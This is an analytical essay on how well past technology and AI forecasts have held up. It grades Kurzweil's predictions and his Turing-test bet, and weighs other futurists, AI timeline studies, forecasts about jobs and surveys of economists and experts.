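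| The same book, and a bet in 2002 | A computer passes for human in conversation | by 2029 | open |
| *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | The singularity | 2045 | open |

The singularity is the point at which machine intelligence so far exceeds today's human intelligence that it transforms human life. Kurzweil's chess forecast came true by either of its reported deadlines. His own report gives 1998, while AI for Good, a United Nations program that covered one of his talks, gives 2000.

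Kurzweil repeated the dates 2029 and 2045 in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He has kept the same date for human-level AI for a quarter of a century, while the AI Futures Project moved some of its dates by several years within one year. The fixed date makes his forecast easy to check, but he has hardly adjusted it for anything that happened during that time.

The date was bold in 1999, but by 2006 it was no longer far outside expert opinion. In a poll that year, which Kurzweil cites, researchers at a conference marking 50 years of AI predicted when a computer would pass the Turing test. In that test, a judge chats by text with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. The two most popular answers were 25 years and 50 years, or 2031 and 2056.

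### Seven gradings

Most gradings cover the predictions for 2009, and Kurzweil did two of them himself. John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, reports the first in *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). In January 2010 Kurzweil counted 108 predictions and rated 89 entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. By October he counted 147, of which he rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

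Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted graders with no stake in the outcome. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) first graded ten randomly chosen predictions alone. He also divided the text into 172 statements and recruited volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. He repeated the exercise in 2020 for the 2019 predictions, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* summarizes the results. The programmer Dan Luu separately checked a Wikipedia list of predictions that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited to support the 86 percent figure.

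| Predictions for | Sample | Graders | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 108 predictions | Kurzweil, January 2010 | 94 percent | 3 percent |
| 2009 | 147 predictions | Kurzweil, October 2010 | 86 percent | 2 percent |
| 2009 | 10 predictions, chosen at random | Armstrong | 50 percent | 40 percent |
| 2009 | 172 statements | 9 volunteers | 42 percent | 46 percent |
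| 2009 | The same book's statements | A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia | 30 percent | 57 percent |
| 2019 | 105 statements | 34 volunteers | 24 percent | 67 percent |
| Various years | A Wikipedia list | Luu | 7 percent | not stated |

The graders left the remaining statements undecided or, in Kurzweil's reports, called them partially correct. In the 2019 study, the volunteers chose "false", the lowest grade, 52 percent of the time.

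Kurzweil complained that critics picked out a few misses and ignored everything he got right. That was a fair objection to some critics, but not to Armstrong, who graded a random sample. If 86 percent of the predictions had been true by Armstrong's standard, the chance of finding five or fewer true ones in a random ten would have been less than 1 percent. The two men must therefore have used different standards, and the nine volunteers' grades were closer to Armstrong's.

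A score of 30 to 50 percent can still be respectable, because there are many ways to be wrong when predicting that computers will have no moving parts or that most wars will be between nations and small bands of terrorists. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged the predictions surprisingly good and Kurzweil's own assessment of them very inaccurate. This praise is weak because nobody knows what a well-informed person would have scored in 1999. Other futurists provide one comparison, and several of them scored badly too.

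The drop in accuracy between Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and those for 2019 is probably the most useful result in the table. The share graded true or mostly true fell from 42 percent for predictions made ten years ahead to 24 percent for those made twenty years ahead. Armstrong took both sets from the same book and used the same five-point scale, although mostly different people did the grading.

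### Why the scores differ so much

Graders first have to decide what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in the chapter and later 147, while Armstrong found 63 paragraphs and split them into 172 statements. Splitting a prediction can raise or lower the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads, which would steer cars automatically, would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half the points for a failed prediction because he had added that local roads would stay the same.

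Many of the 172 statements in the sample also depend on each other, so together they contain much less information than 172 independent forecasts would. If chips get faster, a forecaster who predicted faster laptops, supercomputers and phones gets three points for one insight. A forecaster who made several predictions about a technology such as virtual reality likewise loses several points at once if it disappoints.

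The grades also depend on how late predictions are counted. Kurzweil argues that he wrote about decades and not single years, so a prediction for 2009 that comes true in 2011 is essentially correct. He gives the example of his own bet that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. If it happens in 2033, he loses the money, but he thinks he will still have been closer to the truth than a critic who expected it to take centuries. This is a reasonable argument about who understood the technology better, but it doesn't help someone who needs the date, and it makes little sense to call a ten-year forecast right if it comes true several years late. Kurzweil has not always mentioned this allowance. AI for Good quotes him as saying that 86 percent of the predictions "were correct to the year", but his own report says 78 percent came true on time.

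Vague wording makes it even easier for a sympathetic grader to mark a forecast correct. Kurzweil wrote that cables "are disappearing" and graded this as correct because it doesn't mean that they have disappeared. He also took credit for computer displays in eyeglasses because a few companies sold them. He defended the claim that computers are commonly embedded in clothing by pointing to phones and music players in pockets. A good test of such defenses, from IEEE Spectrum, is whether the statement was already true when he made it. In 2005 Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. If that meant only that people would carry small devices that do a computer's work, many people in his audience already had one.

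A grade can also depend on how the prediction is measured. Kurzweil predicted that people would conduct at least half of all transactions online by 2009, and he graded this as correct because currency traders exchanged trillions of dollars a day electronically. He was probably right if transactions are measured by the amount of money moved. But online sales made up only about 4 percent of US retail sales that year, so a reader who took "transactions" to mean everyday purchases would call the prediction false.

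The volunteers didn't always know how widespread a technology was, and people who volunteer to check a famous futurist may be unusually skeptical. According to the method notes for *Assessing Kurzweil*, 18 people signed up through the forum Less Wrong and a Reddit group about the future, but only nine did any grading, too few for the exact percentages to mean much. Still, ignorance of new technology is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points between the volunteers' grades and Kurzweil's own.

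### Two predictions graded both ways

Kurzweil's main economic prediction was that the ten years to 2009 would bring "continuous economic expansion and prosperity", despite occasional corrections, because of the knowledge content of products and services. He graded it as correct. He also predicted that people would create most text by dictating to a computer, and he called that prediction partially correct.

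| Part of the prediction | Generous grade | Strict grade |
|---|---|---|
| The economy is larger in 2009 than in 1999 | true | true |
| It expanded continuously | true, apart from "corrections" | false |
| The decade was prosperous | true | false |
| Knowledge-rich products were the cause | true | undecided |
| People create most text by dictation | partly true | false |
| They still use keyboards | true | true |
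| Dictation software is far more accurate than human transcribers | partly true | false |

Kurzweil supports the economic grade with a table of GDP. After inflation, the US economy grew 20 percent between 1999 and 2009, and it shrank only in the last year. But those ten years included two recessions, the second of which was the worst since the 1930s. Although Kurzweil expected the decade to be prosperous, output per person grew 9.5 percent in total, or 0.9 percent a year. The long-run American average is about 2 percent a year.

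The economic prediction, taken as a single claim, is therefore true by Kurzweil's grading and false by a strict reader's. If it is split into four parts and graded strictly, it scores one out of four. The one correct part is that the economy would be larger after ten years, which is nearly always true of the US economy.

Kurzweil replies that GDP misses most of the improvement in technology. He argues that the memory and processing power of a 2009 iPhone would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in 1999. He is partly right, because although US statisticians have adjusted computer prices for quality since the 1980s, they still miss much of the value of free services and entirely new products. But this is a weak defense of his prediction, since by that standard almost any decade with better gadgets would count as a boom. People who expect fast growth from AI may make the same argument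 if GDP grows more slowly than they expect.

Kurzweil's prediction that people would create most text by dictation is a clearer miss. He points out that a dictation app became one of the most popular free iPhone apps in December 2009, but he acknowledges that people did not create most text that way. The app shows that the technology was available by the end of 2009, but the prediction was about how most people would use it. A strict grader would give his whole paragraph zero if it counts as one prediction. If it is split into three, it gets one point, for the unremarkable prediction that people would still use keyboards.

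### Which subjects Kurzweil got right

In the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil*, a reader who had graded the earlier predictions suggested that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. The examples only partly support this. Kurzweil did well on hardware when he predicted wider use of technology that already existed. Portable computers outsold desktops by 2009, wireless connections became routine, and solid-state memory replaced moving parts in small devices. He did badly when he predicted new kinds of hardware, such as carbon nanotube chips, which were still nowhere near replacing silicon in 2020. He also said that three-dimensional chips were common in 2009, when they were a niche product.

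Kurzweil did worse on biology. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. US life expectancy rose by less than two years over that decade. He had started from an annual gain of almost half a year, when the American trend was closer to 0.2 years.

He also graded some misses in medicine as correct. He predicted that bioengineered treatments would have reduced the toll of cancer and heart disease by 2009, and he graded this correct because death rates from both had fallen. The cancer death rate fell 11 percent between 1999 and 2007, but he attributes much of that to better imaging and says the effect of the new gene-based drugs would show up only in statistics after 2007. The figures therefore can't show that these drugs had reduced cancer deaths.

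Virtual reality and touch at a distance were the clearest failures. The 34 graders of the 2019 predictions agreed unanimously on only five statements, and they called all five false. These concerned three-dimensional phone calls, projections that people could mistake for someone in the room, fully convincing artificial touch, and the popularity of remote physical contact for medicine and sex. The two statements the graders found most accurate were that a human underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a major political issue despite strong encryption.

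Kurzweil's predictions about software look better than those about biology, but mainly on what the software could do. In his 2010 report, he rated his predictions about dictation, spoken interfaces, virtual assistants, and doctors' use of software for diagnosis and advice only "partially correct." In each case he could point to a working product, but far fewer people used it than he had predicted. These grades are especially informative because he had an incentive to grade himself generously.

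So the record fits a slightly different rule from the one the reader proposed. Kurzweil did best at predicting whether computers would be able to do something, and worse at predicting how many people would use it. He did worst where progress required new materials, changes to the human body or machines that imitate touch. This judgment is based on examples, and the predictions differ too much in difficulty for an exact score by subject to mean much.

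### Misses that later came true

A prediction that was false in 2019 may only have been early. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 people would mostly interact with computers through gestures and two-way spoken conversation. Voice assistants could then set a timer or report the weather, but they lost track of a real conversation. ChatGPT could hold one in writing from late 2022 and aloud from 2023, so the capability was about four years late. The prediction is still doubtful, because people do much of their work on computers by typing and clicking. If swiping on a phone counts as a gesture, though, it was already partly true in 2019.

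Kurzweil also wrote that by 2019 people would be beginning to have relationships with automated companions, teachers, caretakers and lovers. Because he only said "beginning", the first companion apps of the late 2010s might be enough to make the forecast correct. It was plainly true a few years later, after language models improved.

| Forecast | Date given | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
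| Computer beats chess champion | by 1998 | 1997 | none |
| Supercomputer reaches 20 million billion calculations per second | 2009 | 2012 | 3 years |
| People commonly use software to translate phone calls or speech | 2009 | late 2010s | 8 to 10 years |
| Computers hold fluent spoken conversations | 2019 | about 2023 | 4 years |
| Life expectancy rises more than a year every year | 2011 | no lasting rise at that pace | at least 15 years |
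| Intelligent highways carry long-distance traffic | 2009 | not in that form | at least 17 years |

The highway prediction shows the risk of giving credit for predictions that seem to come true late. Driverless cars now carry passengers, but companies put the intelligence in the car and started in cities, so the roads Kurzweil described may never exist. The same caution applies to two of the 2019 predictions, that most meetings and most contact between students and teachers would take place at a distance. Both looked true in many places in 2020 because of a pandemic, and many people went back to meeting in person when they could.

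Adding about ten years to Kurzweil's dates, or doubling the time he allowed, corrects some of his misses. In 1999 he predicted human-level AI in 30 years, so the first correction gives 2039 and the second gives 2059. Both dates now look too pessimistic, because neither correction fits the cases closest to AI. Fluent conversation took 24 years instead of 20, and the supercomputer took 13 instead of 10. Stretching the 30 years in the same proportions gives 2035 to 2038. But two cases can't establish a rule, and recent progress in AI is much better evidence about the date than the average error of a book from 1999.

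### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to a charity of the winner's choice, and the Long Now Foundation administers the bet. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out detailed rules for the bet, which most of Kurzweil's predictions lack.

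A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on it or name someone, and those two choose the third member. The committee picks three human judges and three other people, called foils, who compete against the computer. Each judge chats by text with each of the four candidates for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The judges don't know the foils, and the computer may invent a life story. It must then pass in two ways:

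- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the three foils.

The computer could fail a trial on the second condition even if the judges could not tell it from the people, because luck alone would then decide the ranking. It would finish among the top two of the four about half the time, or somewhat more because ties count in its favor. Each test session has at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer must win. Kurzweil can ask for a session before 2029 if he raises the money, although the foundation doesn't have to hold more than two early ones.

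Language models have already passed easier versions of the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, had people chat with a human and an AI model at the same time for five minutes and then say which one was the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act as a particular kind of person, the judges picked it over the real person 73 percent of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, was picked 56 percent of the time.

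This result doesn't settle the bet. Kapor's judges get two hours with each candidate, 24 times as long as Jones and Bergen's judges had, and can return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate something new or look for contradictions. The committee can also choose judges who know the usual signs of a language model, while Jones and Bergen used students and paid online participants. The result does show that ordinary small talk no longer exposes the best models, but not whether they can keep passing as human when a determined expert questions them.

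The bet runs for another three years. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus, and in October 2025 the 525 people who had answered gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning. Metaculus users have also forecast when an AI will first pass a long Turing test with informed judges who try to expose it. Their median answer was May 2029, which implies only slightly better than even odds by the end of that year. The two tests aren't identical, but the gap between the forecasts suggests that the 85 percent figure is less reliable than the number of forecasters makes it look.

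Companies also have little reason to build a machine that would pass the test. Businesses want a model that answers quickly, knows a great deal and identifies itself as an AI, all of which would show a judge that it isn't human. So Kurzweil could lose the bet in 2029 even if AI had become better than people at most work. He could also win it while AI still failed at jobs that take weeks, since the test covers only two-hour conversations.

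### What the record implies about the economy

Kurzweil's record supports the near-term view in one respect. People who extended trends in computing were right to expect machines that play chess, recognize speech and hold a conversation, when many critics thought some of these were very far off. On the most relevant capabilities, he was between one year early and about ten years late. That is a reason to take capability forecasts for the late 2020s seriously, although an error of a few years is enough to make a two-year forecast wrong.

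His record is much less informative about the dates of economic effects, because he rarely gave any that someone could check. He predicted "continuous economic expansion" without giving a growth rate. He also predicted that the greatest gains would be in the stock market, and graded this as partially correct although the Dow Jones index began 1999 a little under 10,000 and ended 2009 a little over it. His third prediction about the wider economy was that economists would come to see falling prices as a good thing. He graded that partially correct too, while complaining that most economists still didn't agree. None of the three was a forecast of how much a new technology would change output or jobs by a given year.

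In his 1990 writing on adoption and work, Kurzweil was more cautious than his reputation suggests. He expected a computer suitable for schools around 2000 but allowed another ten years for schools to adopt it, citing their "historical ten-year lag" with new computer technology. He also expected selling, teaching, strategic decisions and innovation to still need significant human involvement, particularly in the first half of the twenty-first century. Both forecasts are closer to the decade view than to a forecast of mass unemployment by 2028.

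Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is little support for the view that AI will disrupt the economy within two years. If the first human-level AI appears at the end of 2029, exactly on his deadline, the two years from December 2026 will already be over. Someone who trusts Kurzweil completely could still expect large disruption by the end of 2028, but only if AI reaches human level ahead of his deadline or causes the disruption before then. In either case, firms would have to adopt it much faster than they adopted the software he wrote about in 1999.

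## Other predictions about technology and AI, and how they turned out

Kurzweil is one forecaster who mostly used one method, so we can't infer from his results how predictions about technology usually turn out. A wider sample could start with *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century.

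### A hundred forecasts from 1967

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts independently grade the list on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" A forecast passed if its average grade was 2 ("a good prediction of innovation that has materialized") or better. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that about 45 percent passed. Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, graded the same list by himself and found that 49 percent had clearly happened. He thought another 25 percent were close, so a lenient grader could have reported 74 percent.

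About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, but no more than half were right in any of the other eight fields, which included health, materials, defense and aerospace. The panel rated cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business among the best forecasts, and human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining among the worst.

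Albright attributes the difference to the steady fall in the cost of computing and communication, which was already visible in 1967. That supports extending trends, but the list hardly tests timing, because Kahn and Wiener allowed 33 years and a prediction counted as correct whether the innovation arrived in 1970 or 1999. A forecaster who is right 80 percent of the time over 33 years may still be very bad at predicting the two-year period in which an innovation will arrive.

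Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list, but about half of the list failed. Muehlhauser considers a reading of their statement that implies less confidence, but doubts it, because Kahn and Wiener gave odds of up to 5 to 1 (83 percent) for a separate list of "less likely" innovations. They must have thought the innovations on the main list were more likely than that.

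*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. Predictions about technology's effects on society were significantly less accurate than predictions about changes in the technology itself, and the same is true of Kurzweil's predictions.

### Luu's scores for other futurists

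Dan Luu, the programmer who graded Kurzweil's predictions at 7 percent, also graded other people on Wikipedia's list of futurists. They did about as badly, so Luu added some forecasters remembered for predicting well.

| Forecaster | Predictions | Luu's score |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | part of *Visions* (1997) | 3 percent |
| Patrick Dixon, business author | *Futurewise* (1998) | 10 percent |
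| Gerard O'Neill, physicist | the few with dates that had passed | about 0 |
| Alvin Toffler, author of *Future Shock* | mostly too vague | none |
| Steve Yegge, software engineer | nine from 2004 | 50 percent |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | 23 bets, by Caplan's own count | 100 percent |

Luu found that the weak forecasters applied one or two big ideas to everything, knew their subjects only superficially and rarely examined their own misses. Many extended exponential trends without asking what drove them. Dixon, for example, predicted that homes would have many phone lines by 2005 because lines were getting cheaper. The price did fall, but people bought mobile phones instead. The better forecasters knew their field in detail and criticized their own mistakes. Luu puts Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s in this group, although their memos gave too few dates to score their predictions.

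These habits plausibly helped, but Luu chose the good forecasters after seeing their results, which makes it easy to find reasons for their success. Luu also scores more strictly than Albright, giving little credit for a prediction that is only partly true.

We can learn little from Caplan's perfect score about how to predict big changes, because he waits for someone to make an unrealistic claim and then bets against it. Someone who had bet every year that AI would not transform the economy within twelve months would also have won every time, and would keep winning until the year it happened.

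### Early dates for human-level AI

The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do", as *Timeline of AI timelines* records. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. AI was still far from either goal when Simon's date passed in 1985 and Minsky's in the 1990s, and both forecasts about its capability were wrong by decades.

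Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined whether such optimism was typical, using a database of 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had compiled by searching the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range and the median if a source reported many experts' opinions.

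About a third of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied put AI 16 to 25 years away. A forecaster who picks a date that far off can claim to be working on something important with little risk of being proved wrong during their career. The data did not support a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 22 percent of the dates that Armstrong and Sotala could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

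Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not classify people as experts or non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each forecaster had reached a date. Predictions based on expert intuition were labelled "expert authority", but an expert's prediction based on a model got a different label. Kurzweil and four others were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title.

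Grace's group, AI Impacts, had sorted the forecasters by what they worked on, and Armstrong redid part of the analysis using those categories. Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) aim directly at human-level AI, while most AI researchers work on narrower problems.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
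| AGI researchers | 54 percent | 8 percent | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27 percent | 23 percent | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47 percent | 20 percent | about 2030 |
| Everyone else | 13 percent | 50 percent | 2101 |

The groups did differ by decades, but the samples are tiny. The last column includes only six futurists and six people from outside the field, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The correction also doesn't show that experts were more accurate, because most of the predicted dates had not yet passed. But the old finding is no reason to ignore what AI researchers say about timing.

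### Who gets into the sample

Simon's and Minsky's predictions are famous partly because they were so wrong. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the results of a 1973 poll in which the computer scientist Donald Michie asked 63 people working in or around AI when they expected human-level AI. Only 17 expected it within 20 years, while 20 chose 50 years (2023) and 26 chose more than 50. Most respondents were much more cautious than the field's best-known members, but under Armstrong's method a poll like this counts as a single prediction, the same as one person's remark.

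AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes several reasons why published predictions tend to put AI too early. People are more likely to publish a surprising belief than an ordinary one, and someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. People who compile predictions can add to the bias. For example, an earlier version of the dataset included Kurzweil's side of his bet with Kapor but left out Kapor's. AI Impacts estimates that such effects shift the median public prediction earlier by less than a decade.

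Optimists are also more likely to become AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* puts this bias at decades. It is much harder to measure because the optimists may also know more. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, the forecasts of the AGI researchers and futurists in the table will have been closer than those of the supposedly less biased groups.

Lists of famous failed forecasts leave out the successes, so their failure rate is 100 percent whatever the true rate was. They are also unreliable about the failures. Many include a remark attributed to IBM's Thomas Watson, that the world needed about five computers, but nobody has found good evidence that he said it.

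### Radiologists and the 47 percent

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States instead grew about 10 percent over the decade. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers struggled to fill jobs.

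Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and on that narrower claim he was partly right. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that find abnormalities, measure tumors, move urgent scans to the front of the line and sometimes draft an interpretation. But his advice about training radiologists concerned the whole job, and reading scans is only part of it. Radiologists also consult with other doctors, and some perform procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. An aging population also needed more scans.

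So Hinton's forecast about jobs failed for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the AI. This is the best example for the decade view, but medicine is an unusually favorable case because it has rules requiring a licensed person to approve work, and few such rules apply to something like a marketing plan. Jobs can also survive while becoming harder to enter. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, worry that AI is taking over the routine work beginners learn from, although both run training programs and so have an interest in the argument.

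"The Future of Employment", a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, made the famous estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were in occupations with a better than 70 percent chance of being automatable, "perhaps over a decade or two". They and a group of machine learning researchers labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702 occupations.

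Many people took this to mean that 47 percent of jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne had estimated what technology could do, and said they were not trying to predict how many jobs it would eliminate. By 2025 US payrolls had grown by more than 20 million, which refutes the popular reading but not the paper's estimate. That estimate depended heavily on treating each occupation as a unit. In a 2016 study for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked instead at the tasks individual workers did, and put the share of US jobs that could be automated at 9 percent.

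Frey and Osborne were more clearly wrong about which jobs were safe. They expected the need for creative and social skills to limit automation, and their model gave writers and application software developers only about a 4 percent chance of being automatable. But writing and programming were among the first things that language models did well.

### Amodei's forecast about code

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. Infobae reported in October 2026, in "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September", that Anthropic had given the figure in a securities filing. If Anthropic first reached that level in September 2026, the company best placed to fulfill the forecast took 18 months instead of at most six. It may have passed 90 percent earlier, since the figure covers only one month. Amodei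 also seemed to be talking about code in general, not just Anthropic's.

Amodei's forecast of AI's capability was late but not foolish, and someone who dismissed it as hype in September 2025 would have been more wrong than he was a year later. But the share of code written by AI leaves out most of what matters about engineers' work, since they still decide what to build and review the results. Anthropic reported that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If the increase were exactly 45-fold and AI wrote 90 percent of the code, the remaining 10 percent would still be 4.5 times an engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Much of the AI's code may therefore add to what people used to write rather than replace it, and some of it may not be very valuable.

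Programming jobs did not fall in proportion to the share of code written by AI. The Washington Post reported in March 2025 that the number of Americans classed narrowly as "computer programmers", who mostly write code to someone else's design, had fallen by more than a quarter in two years, while the much larger group of software developers had hardly shrunk. Later that year, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in payroll records that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had dropped nearly 20 percent from its late 2022 peak, while older developers kept their jobs.

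Those losses came more than a year before Anthropic reported its 90 percent figure. High interest rates and the end of a hiring boom probably explain part of them, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap when they compared workers within the same firm. Even with a perfect forecast of AI's share of code, nobody could have predicted from it alone that the job prospects of 22-year-old and 45-year-old programmers would diverge.

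### Forecasts that were too slow

Skeptics have also made bad predictions. Less than a decade before the Wright brothers flew, the physicist Lord Kelvin declared heavier-than-air flying machines impossible. The New York Review of Books also quotes *Scientific American*, which wrote in 1909, a year after Ford began selling the Model T, that the car had practically reached the limit of its development.

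Skeptics can be right about a technology's adoption for a long time and still be wrong about how widely it will eventually be used. In 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll, whose doubts about the internet appear in Quartz's review of mid-1990s forecasts, ridiculed the idea that people would soon do their shopping online. He was badly wrong in the long run, but online sales were still a small share of US retail sales in 2009, so a shopkeeper could have relied on his view quite safely for more than ten years.

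Slow forecasts about AI have often concerned problems that seemed to need human insight. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at the board game Go, but it took 19. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished steady work, whose pace people can estimate fairly well, from insight, which they can't schedule. Their example of a problem needing insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and they took its age as a hint that a solution was not close. In November 2026, Understanding AI reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" that Levent Alpöge had proved it with Claude. Forecasters who add decades to their dates because AI still lacks some unknown insight should probably add less than they used to.

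Wise also found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions that the status quo would continue and predictions of change.

### What a base rate can tell us about a forecast made today

A base rate is the share of similar past forecasts that came true, but it is hard to decide which forecasts count as similar. The scores above range from about 0 to 100 percent, depending on the subject, how bold the claims were and how strictly the grader judged them. None of the scores comes from a set of two-year forecasts about the whole economy.

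In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two had a significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts did better when they covered shorter periods and when they used quantitative methods. The near-term view has both features, since it looks only two years ahead and relies on measured trends. However, short forecasts are usually easier because little changes in the time they cover, and a short deadline makes a prediction of enormous change harder to fulfill.

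Kahn and Wiener's list allows a rough calculation. If an innovation has a 45 percent chance of arriving within 33 years, and the chance is the same every year, the chance that it arrives in any given two years is:

1 − (1 − 0.45)^(2/33) ≈ 3.6 percent

Using the 80 percent success rate for computers and communication gives 9 percent. These figures are for new technologies, and Wise's finding suggests that a forecast of economic effects should start from a lower figure.

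That base rate is only a starting point, because there is also evidence specific to AI. In 2026, hundreds of millions of people already use it, and it is improving quickly. Suppose someone starts at 9 percent, or odds of about 1 to 10, and thinks today's evidence is five times as likely if large disruption is two years away as if it is not. The odds become about 5 to 10, a probability of one third. The probability would be 17 percent if the evidence were only twice as likely, and 67 percent if it were twenty times as likely. A low base rate can therefore justify demanding strong evidence for a two-year forecast, but not ignoring that evidence.

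## Surveys and forecasting tournaments, and how they have scored

Surveys and forecasting tournaments draw on what people now know about AI, which a base rate from old forecasts leaves out. They record current judgments as dates and numbers that can be scored later. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and 14 co-authors ran the most detailed survey on growth, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Several of them work at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which has run a series of such projects on AI.

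Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are selected for a measured record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. The survey closed in February 2026 and took eight hours on average, which is far more thought than most polls get. But only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted, or 3 percent, completed it, and only two of the 69 economists came from the researchers' list of famous economists.

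### Three scenarios for AI in 2030

Karger and colleagues described three levels of AI that might exist by the end of 2030. They asked how likely a panel of experts would be to pick each one as the best overall match.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI does half of those that take an experienced person a day | AI does almost all of those that take five days | AI surpasses every human freelancer |
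| Research | AI writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Automated labs make rapid advances, for example in solar cells | Years of research take months or days |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 39 percent | 47 percent | 14 percent |
| Superforecasters' average probability | 45 percent | 42 percent | 13 percent |
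| The public's average probability | 41 percent | 41 percent | 18 percent |

An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a human, but firms need not be using it yet. On average, economists and "AI experts", a group made up of AI company employees and policy researchers, hardly differ about what AI will be able to do in 2030. The AI experts gave moderate or rapid progress a 62 percent chance, and the economists gave it 61 percent.

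Software has improved quickly since the survey closed. In METR's November measurement, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If they succeed at half of those tasks, they have passed the slow scenario's standard. They still fall short of the moderate scenario's, which requires almost all five-day jobs. Economists answering today would probably give the slow scenario a probability below 39 percent.

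### What they expect if progress is rapid

| Median forecast of US GDP growth, percent a year | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029 if progress is rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

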